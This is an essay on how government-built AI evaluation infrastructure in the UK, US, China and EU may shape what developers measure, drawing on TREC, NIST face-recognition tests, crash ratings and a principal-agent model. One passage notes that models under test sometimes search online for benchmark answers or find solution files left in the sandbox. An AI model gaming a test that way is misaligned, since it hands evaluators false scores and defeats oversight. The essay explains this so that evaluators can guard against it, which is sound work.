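# Government-built AI evaluation infrastructure and its influence on what developers measure and optimise

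## What government evaluation infrastructure is and how it might influence developers

Evaluation infrastructure is the shared software, test data, computing environments and published results used to test AI models. Governments now build or pay for some of it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, known as the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) gives away its testing software. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, runs an isolated test environment. NIST also houses a centre that tests advanced models, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then CAISI, and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. China requires certain public generative AI services to complete a procedure called filing, which includes a safety assessment, before launch. The European Union's AI Act allows the AI Office,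 the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, to test those models.

The official reasons for testing are fairly modest. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, wrote that outside tests can check companies' claims, help companies fix weaknesses and warn governments of what is coming, and that state testers can add knowledge of national security threats. It thought the science was too young for a test to certify any system as safe. A government that supplies tests might also shift what companies measure and optimise without ordering them to do anything, and this effect, if real, would matter more. Developers compare their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and they have some reason to train for a score that customers or officials watch.

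### One test item, from task to result

A hypothetical test item might store the code word "heron-4471" on a small Linux machine, in a file that only the administrator should be able to read. The model gets an ordinary user's account and is told to find the word. Testers call this a "capture the flag" challenge, and UK AISI uses the format extensively because it can cover many skills and a program can mark the answers.

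The task consists of the instruction and a target, here the code word. A benchmark might contain a hundred such tasks. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together official testers from nine countries and the EU, advises testers to decide beforehand what they mean to measure. This matters even for a task this simple, because a model that finds the code word has shown skill with one kind of misconfiguration and perhaps nothing else.

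An evaluation framework then runs the item. This software sends the instruction to the model, handles errors, records what happens and scores the answer, but the tester decides what to test. In *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's free framework, the tester assembles a dataset of inputs and targets, a "solver" that gets an answer out of the model, and a scorer. For the heron item, the solver is a loop. The model replies with a command, such as one to list the files in a folder, and the framework runs it on the test machine and sends back the output. The loop repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches the tester's limit on messages, time or cost.

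The commands run inside a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine, so that a model trying out attacks cannot damage anything else. Isolation also protects the measurement. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that models sometimes search for benchmark answers online or find solution files left in the environment. Either would let a model produce "heron-4471" without breaking in. Testers may still have reason to loosen these conditions. In one cyber evaluation, UK AISI allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to find the most the models could do. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, this limits how directly the results apply to normal customer use. A testbed is a controlled environment, run by the tester, in which systems attempt set tasks.

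Scoring the heron item takes one line of code, which checks whether the submission contains the code word. A text match would not work if the item asked the model to explain how the administrator should repair the fault. For questions like that, testers write a rubric stating what a full or partial answer must contain, and have a language model grade against it. The choice of grader is easy to overlook because, in Inspect's standard scorer for checking facts, the model under test grades its own answers unless the tester names another. UK AISI calibrates its automatic graders with scores from human experts, and the international network advises all testers to check a sample against human judgement.

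A model's score depends on how the tester counts successes. Suppose the model finds the word in four of ten attempts. Averaged over attempts, it scores 40% on the item. If any success in ten counts (testers call this pass@10), it scores 100%, and if it must succeed in most attempts, it scores zero. The average describes typical performance, while pass@10 comes closer to what a patient attacker could get. Scores are also subject to sampling error. If a model solves 40 of 100 items, each tried once, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, so a rival that scores 45% is not clearly better. A usable report therefore gives the counting rule, the uncertainty, the model version and the settings, and the tester keeps the full logs.

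Publishing a test item may spoil it, because a later model whose training data include the item can answer from memory. This is the clearest case of overfitting to a test, where the score improves without a matching improvement in the ability or safety the test is meant to measure. A held-out test, whose questions the tester keeps from developers, reduces this risk, but outsiders cannot inspect the questions either.

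### Four layers a government can control

Different organisations can supply different stages of an evaluation. For a government, these stages fall into four layers: the software; the test content; the place where tests run, along with access to the models; and the publication or use of the results. Controlling one layer gives a government surprisingly little control over the others.

Inspect provides software for evaluations but not the rest of the infrastructure. UK AISI develops it with Meridian Labs. An AI developer can download it, load private questions, run them on its own computers and show nobody the score. *Inspect Evals* is a large public collection of ready-made tests for Inspect, with a benchmark registry, or catalogue, where outside authors can list their own tests. UK AISI contributed to the collection, but Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, maintains it and accepts code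 changes only from contributors it has approved beforehand.

NIST has nearly the reverse arrangement, in which it runs the testbed and publishes the results but others supply the content. *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes how outside "data providers" bring a dataset and a task, "model providers" volunteer their models, and NIST tests the models on data that developers cannot see and posts the scores under each model's name. In the early phases, NIST also chooses which offers of data to accept. According to NIST's *FAQs* on the programme, the first three tests concern quantum dots, genomics data and video events. At launch in July 2026, there were results from only one model, and the testbed can measure only the models that developers volunteer.

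The same gap appears where the government keeps the content secret. The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026) directs federal agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers decide whether to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing.

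China's rules influence the content of tests in a different way. The Standardization Administration of China, in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), listed 31 types of risk and required that at least 90% of sampled outputs be free of all of them. A reference appendix to the standard describes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers every type and is updated at least once a month. The state therefore sets the structure of the test and the pass mark, but someone still has to write the questions.

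The EU's strength is its legal power to gain access to models. *Article 92* of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, with fines for refusal. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), that access may cover source code, model weights (the numbers that training produces), the hosting infrastructure, and up to everything the developer's own employees can access. The Commission may also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the testers did. But the regulation's articles on evaluations don't specify any software or set of questions, so the usefulness of this access depends on the tests the Commission brings.

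The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has faced a shortage of access to models. It wrote that to find out what a model can do, testers need a version trained only to be helpful, the ability to turn safeguards off, and the means to train the model further. If the public version of a model refuses to look for the word "heron-4471", a tester without such access can't tell whether the model could have found it.

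The last layer is publication, which a government can have and leave unused. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the US centre had stopped publishing its research. The centre cannot have stopped publishing entirely, since a NIST list includes a CAISSI draft on evaluation practices that is open for comment until February 2027.

### Four routes of influence

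Government infrastructure can influence developers most gently through convenience, since a free tool becomes the default because building another takes time and money. When the UK government released Inspect, it said the release would allow "a consistent approach to AI safety evaluations around the world" (*AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*, 2024). Inspect now comes with over 200 ready-made evaluations, and the international network's guide points new testers to it and to Moonshot, another framework with many benchmarks built in. Guidance can work in the same way. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced voluntary draft advice in January 2026 on choosing, running and reporting benchmark tests.

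This route may determine which tests a company runs without affecting its training. It can also influence developers in ways that nobody chose. The network's guide warns that automating grading favours whatever software can easily score. The heron item appeals to a tester partly because it is easy to score, while a vaguer but more important question about the same machine might never enter the benchmark.

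Public scores can influence developers through reputation. A developer that expects buyers to read a leaderboard has a reason to do well on it, though not necessarily on anything else. This requires a named result and an audience that believes it, so results that only officials read cannot have this effect. NIST itself gives readers reasons for caution, since it endorses no product and warns that scores on its few current tasks should not be expected to carry over to new ones.

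Evaluations have consequences for developers when laws or purchasing decisions depend on them. A Chinese service that is required to file cannot properly launch until it has done so. The threat is less direct in the EU, where a developer can be fined for refusing access, but a bad result hurts it only to the extent that the result is evidence of a breach of the AI Act. Government purchasing can give even a voluntary test consequences without a new prohibition, if a poor score can lose the developer a sale. NIST's list of publications includes an agreement under which CAISI supports evaluation at the procurement stage for the General Services Administration, the US federal government's purchasing agency.

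Evaluation can also give the state information that developers hold. UK AISI asks companies for regular technical discussions before and during a test, including the results of their internal evaluations. Under Article 92, the AI Office may open a similar dialogue before it requests access. What the state learns can then affect the product. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, UK AISI's findings inform its everyday dealings with AI companies and help them decide how to deploy their models. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI in which UK AISI researchers look for vulnerabilities and help strengthen safeguards. Such work might change a model without any published score or legal order, but outsiders will then find it hard to tell which changes the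 state asked for and which the company would have made anyway.

### The four systems compared

The UK and the US still rely on developers' consent to testing. Britain had announced no mandatory pre-release testing as of August 2026, according to eWeek. CAISSI works through voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The terms of the newer US voluntary framework for testing frontier models are harder to judge, because the government finalised it in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

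| | UK | US | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Inspect, free to all | NIST's scoring system, in its own testbed | None named in the filing standard | None named in the evaluation rules |
| Test content | UK AISI's own tests; outside authors' public tests | Outside data providers; a classified cyber benchmark | State list of risks, size of question bank and pass mark | Not fixed by the evaluation rules |
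| Place and access | By agreement with developers | NIST testbed; early access by agreement | The provider's service and records | On the Commission's demand, up to staff-level access |
| Use of results | Advice to developers, policy, public reports | Leaderboard, assessments, cyber designation | Filing before launch | Checks on compliance and systemic risk; possible fines |
| Voluntary? | Yes | Yes | No, for services that must file | No, once the Commission requests access |
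| Who sees results | Developers and government partners; the public in part | The public for the leaderboard; officials for the classified test, developers "as appropriate" | The provider and the filing authority | The Commission; the provider, if it faces a fine |

One view is that whoever builds the common test steers the field, because developers run the tests that are available and then train for what those tests measure. The rival view is that developers change what they do only when a test has consequences. Which view is right depends on whether developers do change their behaviour, whether the tests stay valid once developers optimise against them, and who ends up controlling the tests. Control matters because a public tester can be captured, meaning that it stops serving the public and comes to serve those it tests, supplies or reports to.

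## The view that whoever builds the common test steers the field

The case for this view is mostly historical. Several times since the 1980s, an American public agency or an insurers' institute has built a test that rival teams shared, and the teams have spent years getting better at whatever it measured. Supporters expect that a government could do the same for AI models fairly cheaply if it supplied good tests early and kept running them.

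### The common task method

Common tests began as a way to restore trust. In the 1960s the engineer J. R. Pierce reviewed American research on machine translation and concluded that it was producing attractive theories instead of working systems. Funding then nearly vanished for decades. From 1987 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, organised most of its speech and language research around formal tests, at first to guard against fraud.

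The linguist Mark Liberman calls this arrangement the common task method. An organiser publishes training examples with their correct answers. Teams enrol and build systems to predict the answers, and a referee scores the systems automatically on data the teams have not seen. NIST prepared the hidden data and acted as referee for DARPA's machine translation research. According to Cieri, Liberman and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing*, DARPA wanted to add rigour by giving everyone the same objectives, data and evaluation methods. Their organisation, the Linguistic Data Consortium, started in 1992 because researchers had too little data they could share.

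The organiser of a common test influences the field largely by defining success. In speech recognition, the usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. A mistaken surname counts the same as a mistaken "the", even though a customer might care more about the surname, and a team that wants to lead the rankings has to work to that measure.

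NIST ran these tests repeatedly. In January 1992, about a month before the field's workshop, it sent two discs of test speech to Carnegie Mellon University, Dragon Systems, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and SRI International for a trial run. Later tests used harder material. In a 1995 pilot on a public radio business programme, the best system had a word error rate of 27%. In the 1998 broadcast news tests, the best rate was 13.5%. That is an average fall of about 21% a year, which fits Liberman's summary that error rates under this method fall by a fixed percentage each year until they reach a floor that depends on the task and the quality of the data. The comparison is loose because the two tests used different recordings.

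Researchers may also keep using a shared test after it stops being useful. For years, they kept reporting results on Switchboard, a set of telephone conversations that NIST had used in a 2000 evaluation. One team later reported a record error rate of 4.3%, but acknowledged that most of the speakers also appeared in the training data and that researchers had tuned their systems on the test set.

The boldest claim for the method is that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that applied the method systematically. This may be true, but it doesn't show that the method caused the success, because fields with plenty of data and clear right answers are both easier to test and easier for a machine to learn.

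### TREC and the economic study of its return

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST has run since 1992, is a better case because someone tried to measure its effect. The NIST researcher Donna Harman had built a large collection of documents for DARPA, and she persuaded the agency to release it and let rival groups compare their search methods on it. The first TREC collection held about 750,000 documents, while the largest in common use until then held about 12,000. Each collection also contained a set of queries and human judgements of which documents were relevant to each one, so any group could score its own system and compare the result with everyone else's.

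For *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (2010), Rowe, Wood and colleagues surveyed people who worked on search. Of 93 respondents in the United States, 75% had published papers that used TREC data, and 71% had applied TREC's evaluation methods to other data. Almost half had used the collections for tasks that TREC never set. NIST had therefore changed how people measured search well beyond its own competition. IBM also wrote, in a chapter that NIST quotes in its slides on the programme, that taking part had helped improve its products and services.

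The study is best known for its estimate that every dollar NIST and its partners invested returned $3.35 to $5.07 to search researchers. Rowe and colleagues asked respondents how much TREC's resources were worth to them. They discounted all costs and benefits to 1991 at 7% a year, which gave costs of about $15.9 million. The lower return counts only the respondents' own benefits, which came to $53.3 million. The higher one extrapolates to organisations that had not answered, which raised the benefits to $80.7 million. Neither figure includes any gain to people who use search engines.

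These numbers should be treated with caution because NIST commissioned the study and 91 of the 93 respondents had used TREC's test collections, so the survey mostly reached people who had already found the programme useful. The most striking estimate, of TREC's contribution to web search, is the weakest. Respondents thought that people could find what they wanted on the web in 2009 in about half the time it took in 1999, and on average they credited TREC with 32% of the improvement. But Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, who praised TREC for reviving search research, told Rowe and colleagues that its influence on web search had weakened from the early 2000s, when its collections stopped keeping up with the volumes that search companies handled. That period covers most of the decade respondents were judging. The evidence that TREC changed research practice is much stronger than the evidence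 that it produced any particular share of the progress.

### The proposal that governments measure AI

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark of the AI developer Anthropic applied this kind of experience to AI policy. They proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure AI systems and repeat the measurements over time, both to get better information and to gain "the ability to exert greater influence over the AI ecosystem".

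They expected the influence to work in several ways. A government that could measure fairness, for example, could publish a ranking of the fairest systems. Buyers would know more about the products, companies would compete for the top places, and a company with a harmful product would risk bad publicity. Whittlestone and Clark also imagined ranking products by how efficiently they use computing power, as an AI equivalent of Energy Star, the American label for energy-efficient products. Where no good measure existed, a government could create one, such as a set of recordings in different regional accents to find out which accents speech recognition handles badly. It could then pay for research that improved the scores.

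Clark and his co-author argued that governments should set the objectives and keep the core data, though contractors and universities could do some of the work. If governments did nothing, they predicted, private companies would fill the gap with measurement schemes that served "narrow commercial interests rather than broad, civic interests". Clark worked for a developer, so this was partly an insider's warning about the industry.

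Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments test what any customer could buy, and they explicitly did not ask for privileged access to companies' internal information. This approach works for finished products but less well for unreleased models or for finding out what a model could do without its safeguards, so UK AISI has asked developers for more access.

One of Whittlestone and Clark's own examples is also evidence against the strongest version of the view. From 2015 to 2017, Amazon held an annual contest in which robots picked items from shelves and stowed them. Whittlestone and Clark understood that Amazon ended it because progress had been slower than the company hoped. They reasonably concluded that robotics needed better public testing, but the contest had already given the field a common, repeated task with a clear commercial use, and progress was still too slow for Amazon.

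### Face recognition after NIST's demographic findings

Whittlestone and Clark's main example of useful government testing was NIST's work on face recognition. Developers send their software to NIST, which runs it on photographs from government files. The software scores how similar two photographs are and reports a match if the score passes a threshold. A false positive matches photographs of two different people, which could let an impostor through a border gate, while a false negative fails to match two photographs of the same person.

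NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) measured how these errors varied between groups, using 189 algorithms from 99 developers and 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. For each algorithm, it applied the same threshold to everyone, as most working systems do. Most academic studies had compared groups at equal false positive rates, which hides differences in those rates. In the NIST study, false positive rates often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually varied by less than a factor of 3. In good-quality application photographs, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia. A number of algorithms from China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data is one cause.

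NIST published the results for each algorithm in more than 1,200 pages of charts. In Biometric Update's *NIST's Patrick Grother on bias, biometrics evolution*, Grother said the long annexes were meant "to push demographic performance data back to the developers". His example was Onfido, an identity-checking company that was reducing disparities by repeatedly sampling under-represented groups during training. At an industry webinar, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans for further biometrics bias evaluation unveiled in EAB webinar*, Vincent Despiegel of the biometrics company Idemia discussed balancing the training data and finding a better loss function, the formula that training minimises. These are changes to how companies build the product, as the view predicts, but NIST may not have caused them. Onfido presented its method only about three months after the report came out, so the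 work had probably begun earlier, and academic audits had already put the subject in the news.

NIST's influence on what vendors advertise is easier to see. Idemia announced that its algorithm was more than twice as fair as the 20 most accurate competitors in NIST's results, as Biometric Update reported in *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*. Paravision issued a study of its own NIST results, which Biometric Update covered in *Paravision emphasizes importance of FMR Max in fight against biometric bias*. Vendors had begun to compete on fairness, which few buyers could have compared before.

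Vendors could also choose the comparison that suited them. In 2022 NIST favoured a measure that divides the highest group error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates, so a score of 1 means every group has the same rate. Corsight announced that its false match rates for the Black and white test groups were equal, but its false match score on NIST's measure was 20.63, meaning one group's rate was about 20 times the mean. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reported both the claim and the score, and said that bias had decreased overall, though it was hard to measure by how much. Vendors' false match scores ranged from just over 6 to over 300. NIST's current table, in *FRTE Demographics*, gives several summary measures side by side, which makes it harder for a vendor to present one flattering number as the whole result.

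The improvement seems to have continued in related products. In May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that demographic disparities were falling in the newest age-estimation algorithms developers sent to NIST.

### Crash ratings, fuel tests and Volkswagen

Car testing provides some of the best evidence that a test can change a product, and that it can change the wrong thing. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, crashes new cars and publishes ratings, but it cannot keep a car off the market. In 2012 it introduced the "small overlap" test, in which a car travelling at 40 miles per hour hits a rigid barrier with only a quarter of its width, on the driver's side. This kind of crash bypasses most of the structure that protects people in a head-on collision.

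At first, about 10% of the tested vehicles earned a good rating and 40% a poor one, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). By mid-2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating. The manufacturers strengthened the occupant compartment and in some cases extended the bumper (IIHS, 2017). The changes appear to have saved lives. After adjusting for vehicle type, weight and driver demographics, IIHS found that drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones. It expects the benefit to be larger in small overlap crashes, which cannot be identified in the federal crash data.

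IIHS then repeated the crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings (*Small overlap gap*, 2016). Only one would have earned a good rating, while three would have been acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4's passenger side than into its driver's side, and the door came open. Several manufacturers had improved little more than what IIHS was testing. They had not cheated, since IIHS had encouraged them to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly.

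The institute solved this by rating the passenger side as well, and by 2023 virtually every vehicle it tested earned a good rating on both sides. It already had a cheaper remedy for roof strength. Mays reported in *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection* that IIHS picks which side of the roof to test at random, so manufacturers have to reinforce both.

Official tests of fuel use and emissions had worse results. In Europe, the gap between fuel consumption in the laboratory and on the road widened for years, partly because manufacturers knew the test cycle in advance and could prepare cars for it. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run their pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

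Volkswagen's engineers did respond to the common test, so in a sense the case supports the view that tests steer a field. They responded because the company could not legally sell the cars without passing, and the test was predictable enough that they could pass it without building a clean car.

### Would these fields have improved anyway?

One objection is that speech recognition, search and face recognition would have improved without NIST, as computers became faster and data more plentiful. Much of the evidence above doesn't rule this out. For instance, Idemia's false rejection rate fell from 13% in 2017 to 0.4% in 2021, but part of that period came before NIST's demographic report, and the rate measures general accuracy.

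The TREC evidence is a little better. Rowe and colleagues cite work by Buckley, Singhal and Mitra, who ran search systems from successive years on the original 1992 collection. Most had improved significantly by 1997, and the three researchers' own system gained 20% to 25% a year on average. Because the collection stayed the same, the gains can't have come from easier tests, but they might have happened without TREC. The stronger argument is that no other organisation was then working to provide large collections and standard methods, so the field would probably have waited longer for both without NIST.

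The two sides of a car share a manufacturer, a model year and the available technology, so a general improvement in safety should have helped the passenger side about as much as the driver's side. In the crash tests, several of the seven SUVs clearly did not show this. IIHS also ran its older "moderate overlap" test on the passenger side of two of the vehicles, and both did well, including the RAV4 that had done so badly in the newer test. Becky Mueller, who led the study, attributed this to countries that drive on the left, which run the moderate test on the opposite side of the car, so a model for the world market has to be strong on both. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, so manufacturers did not have the same reason to strengthen the passenger side for it.

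Seven vehicles are a small sample, and the supports for the steering wheel and pedals make the driver's side somewhat stronger in any car. Those supports might explain the small differences that IIHS found in the Hyundai Tucson and Honda CR-V, but they could hardly explain a difference of 13 inches. The objection is therefore a good one against claims about how much a test speeds up a whole field, but much weaker against the claim that a test decides where the effort goes.

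In each of these cases, the people whose work was tested had reason to care who saw their scores, so none of the cases shows that a test can steer a field merely by being available. DARPA paid for much of the research it tested, and government agencies that buy face recognition asked NIST for the demographic study. IIHS has counted the small overlap result towards its safety awards since 2013.

### What carries over to general-purpose models

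The NIST programmes succeeded partly because they gave researchers data they could not easily get elsewhere. The largest AI developers no longer have this difficulty, because they can write or buy test questions in enormous numbers. Varian's remark about web search suggests that government tests will matter less to them, just as the programme mattered less to search companies once their own data outgrew TREC's. A government has more to offer on subjects where it has information that developers lack, which may include threats to national security.

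Hidden test data are still practical, and NIST's 2026 testbed uses them. NIST can also be a neutral host because it sells no competing model, but it depends on developers to take part. In its face recognition testing, 99 developers did, including many whose results were likely to look bad. Those developers had customers who read NIST's reports, and a new public test of AI models would have to attract similar readers.

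Repetition is harder to achieve with general-purpose models. NIST can test face recognition for decades because the task hardly changes, and vendors can submit a new version to see whether it has improved. Crash tests also stay useful for years. IIHS added the small overlap test in 2012, after most models had earned good ratings in the moderate overlap test for years. But a general-purpose model can go from failing a benchmark to nearly solving it within a year or so. A government then has to replace the test often, and each time it loses the long record that made the older programmes informative.

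The largest difference is in the task itself. Whether two photographs show the same person, or whether a transcript contains the spoken word, has a definite answer. People have no comparable agreement about what would count as a safe general-purpose model, or even about which abilities most need watching. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for governments to track AI capabilities closely, but concedes that benchmarks often miss important ones and that work on modelling the threats is still at an early stage. Whittlestone and Clark's answer was that governments should help create the missing measures. If the view is right, a government would have the most influence where measures are missing, because developers would have no established measure to prefer. A bad government test would also do the most damage there, since developers might follow it just as closely.

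## The view that only tests with consequences change what developers do

In the historical cases where a common test seemed to steer a field, somebody's funding, sales or legal right to sell depended on the result. On the rival view, these consequences steered the field. AI developers respond to pressure from customers, investors and the law, and a free tool or a voluntary test doesn't change that pressure. A company can run the test, keep the score private and continue training its models for whatever sells.

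### The case against testing without consequences

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, put this view most bluntly in *Safety first?* (2024), which concluded that testing means little unless the law lets a regulator approve products before they go on sale. The institute compared AI with medicines, where companies often help regulators decide what a clinical trial should measure, but the regulator can still keep a drug off the market. UK AISI had no such power. Many of the evaluators the institute interviewed also thought that current tests suited companies better than the public. Companies had commercial reasons to measure performance and safety problems that might embarrass them, but weaker reasons to measure harms that might matter more to society.

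In July 2026 the institute was still asking for a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, grants that UK AISI gives companies a "useful free service", but points out that it cannot make them take part or act on what it finds. In December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service, also called for independent evaluation to be required. She compared more than £2 trillion in annual AI spending worldwide with £80 million for UK AISI, as Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported. That ratio is about 25,000 to one, so a public tester is unlikely to gain influence through its spending.

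The record of voluntary promises gives the view some support. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the White House first secured in 2023. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met them. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. But the researchers counted only what the companies had published, and companies have good reason not to publish their security arrangements. The scores also can't show what the better performers would have done without promising anything.

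*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) gives a more direct example. In May 2025 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous model abilities. Outside observers thought the revision weakened several commitments, but no outside body could demand a justification or impose a penalty.

Some of the other evidence for this view is weaker than it looks. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute cited reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give UK AISI the early access it had requested. But eWeek reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had told Parliament that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were all giving early access to their recent core models by July 2026. No British law required this, though access alone doesn't show that a company trains its models differently.

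The chatbot Grok is another doubtful case. In a Commons exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said that UK AISI's pre-release analysis of models had not prevented Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. Grok's developer, xAI, is not one of the three companies that Narayan named, so Grok may not have been tested at all, rather than tested without effect.

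### How a reward moves effort between tested and untested work

Attaching a reward to a test can change behaviour and still make things worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained why with the example of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills that standardised exams measure. Both sides could be right, because pay affects both how hard people work and how they divide their attention.

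A simplified version of the model fits an AI developer. Let e₁ be the effort that the developer puts into whatever a government test measures, and e₂ its effort on safety work that no test measures. The developer has its own reasons for doing both, worth b₁ and b₂ per unit of effort. The state adds a reward w for each unit of tested effort. The developer then chooses e₁ and e₂ to maximise its rewards minus its costs:

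(b₁ + w)e₁ + b₂e₂ − ½(e₁² + e₂²) − c·e₁e₂

The squared terms mean that each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. The number c, here between 0 and 1, measures how far the two tasks compete, for instance because they need the same engineers and computing time. At the best choice, a little more effort on either task adds as much cost as reward, so b₁ + w = e₁ + c·e₂ and b₂ = e₂ + c·e₁. Solving these two equations gives:

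e₁ = (b₁ + w − c·b₂) / (1 − c²)

e₂ = (b₂ − c(b₁ + w)) / (1 − c²)

Suppose that b₁ and b₂ are both 1 and c is 0.5. The table shows what happens as the reward rises.

| Reward (w) | Tested effort (e₁) | Untested effort (e₂) | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |

If the state announces a test and attaches no reward, w stays at zero and neither effort changes. This is the consequences view in its purest form, but it is an assumption of the model, so the model cannot prove it. The reward need not come from a law. If buyers read a public leaderboard, w is already above zero, which is probably what happened with face recognition.

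A reward of 0.5 doubles the tested effort and halves the untested effort. Whether the public gains depends on how the two kinds of work combine. The public gains if one can substitute for the other, because the sum of the two efforts rises. If each is worth little without the other, their product is a better measure of the public benefit, and a reward of 0.5 leaves it unchanged. By that measure, a reward of 0.25 would have been better, and a reward of 1 would eliminate the benefit because the developer would stop doing untested work.

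Holmstrom and Milgrom proved a harsher result for a similar case, in which the best bonus for measured work is zero. This holds when the unmeasured work is essential, measured and unmeasured work draw on the same pool of effort, and the worker will do some work without a bonus. Homeowners, for example, rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, even though lateness is easy to measure and very annoying. Holmstrom and Milgrom argued that this is because homeowners also want courtesy and attention to detail, which are hard to measure and which a builder chasing the bonus would neglect.

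This weakens the case for attaching heavy penalties to today's AI tests. The Ada Lovelace Institute itself thought that existing evaluations were easy to manipulate and gave regulators little information about the safety of finished products. If it was right, approval powers based on those evaluations would give developers a strong incentive to optimise for poor measures of safety. The institute asked for both better tests and stronger powers, and the model is a reason to develop the better tests first.

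The damage is smaller when the tasks compete less. With c at zero, the same reward of 0.5 raises tested effort from 1 to 1.5 and leaves untested effort at 1. Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore recommended giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the others to someone else. A developer could do something similar with separate teams, though they might still compete for computing time. Work on one task can also make the other easier, in which case c is negative. Better tools for recording what a model does, for example, might make both kinds of safety work easier, and then a reward for one would increase effort on both.

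### Permission to sell, government purchasing and legal liability

A test has the strongest consequences when developers must pass it to sell their product, because a developer that fails earns nothing in that market. China's filing procedure comes closest to this for AI, while the European Commission's main powers are to demand access to models and impose fines.

A recent US case shows how quickly a limit on sales can take effect. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a US government directive that restricted foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model three days after its launch. Anthropic suspended access for all customers because restricting only foreign nationals was too difficult. But the dispute concerned a suspected way to bypass the model's safeguards, and RUSI doesn't mention the model failing a common test. The directive changed who could use the model, which is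 much easier than changing what a company trains for.

A pass mark also gives a company just below it a strong reason to improve, but gives none to a company safely above it. Chance can affect who passes, too. If a regulator requires 90 acceptable answers out of 100, a model that gives acceptable answers 92% of the time would still fail about 18% of the time, assuming each question is an independent draw. A regulator can reduce this error by asking more questions or repeating the test, but it has to do so before it blocks a product.

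The threat works only if the developer wants the market badly enough. A developer that withdrew from Britain would avoid the test without changing its model. Jonathan Reynolds, the British business secretary, rejected Metreweli's proposal partly because the leading developers are in the United States and China. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports that he said it was "not as easy" as passing a law. Business Quarter also reports his warning that Britain, acting alone, might lose access to models it needs to defend itself.

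Ritchie answers that a regulator need not block models automatically, and that the power to block them would improve Britain's bargaining position. He adds that a British ban would not stop a pandemic started abroad with a model's help, but could keep the British market free of chatbots that are easily led into sexual conversations with children. This seems right, and it means that a medium-sized country has more influence over how products treat its own residents than over the most extreme risks.

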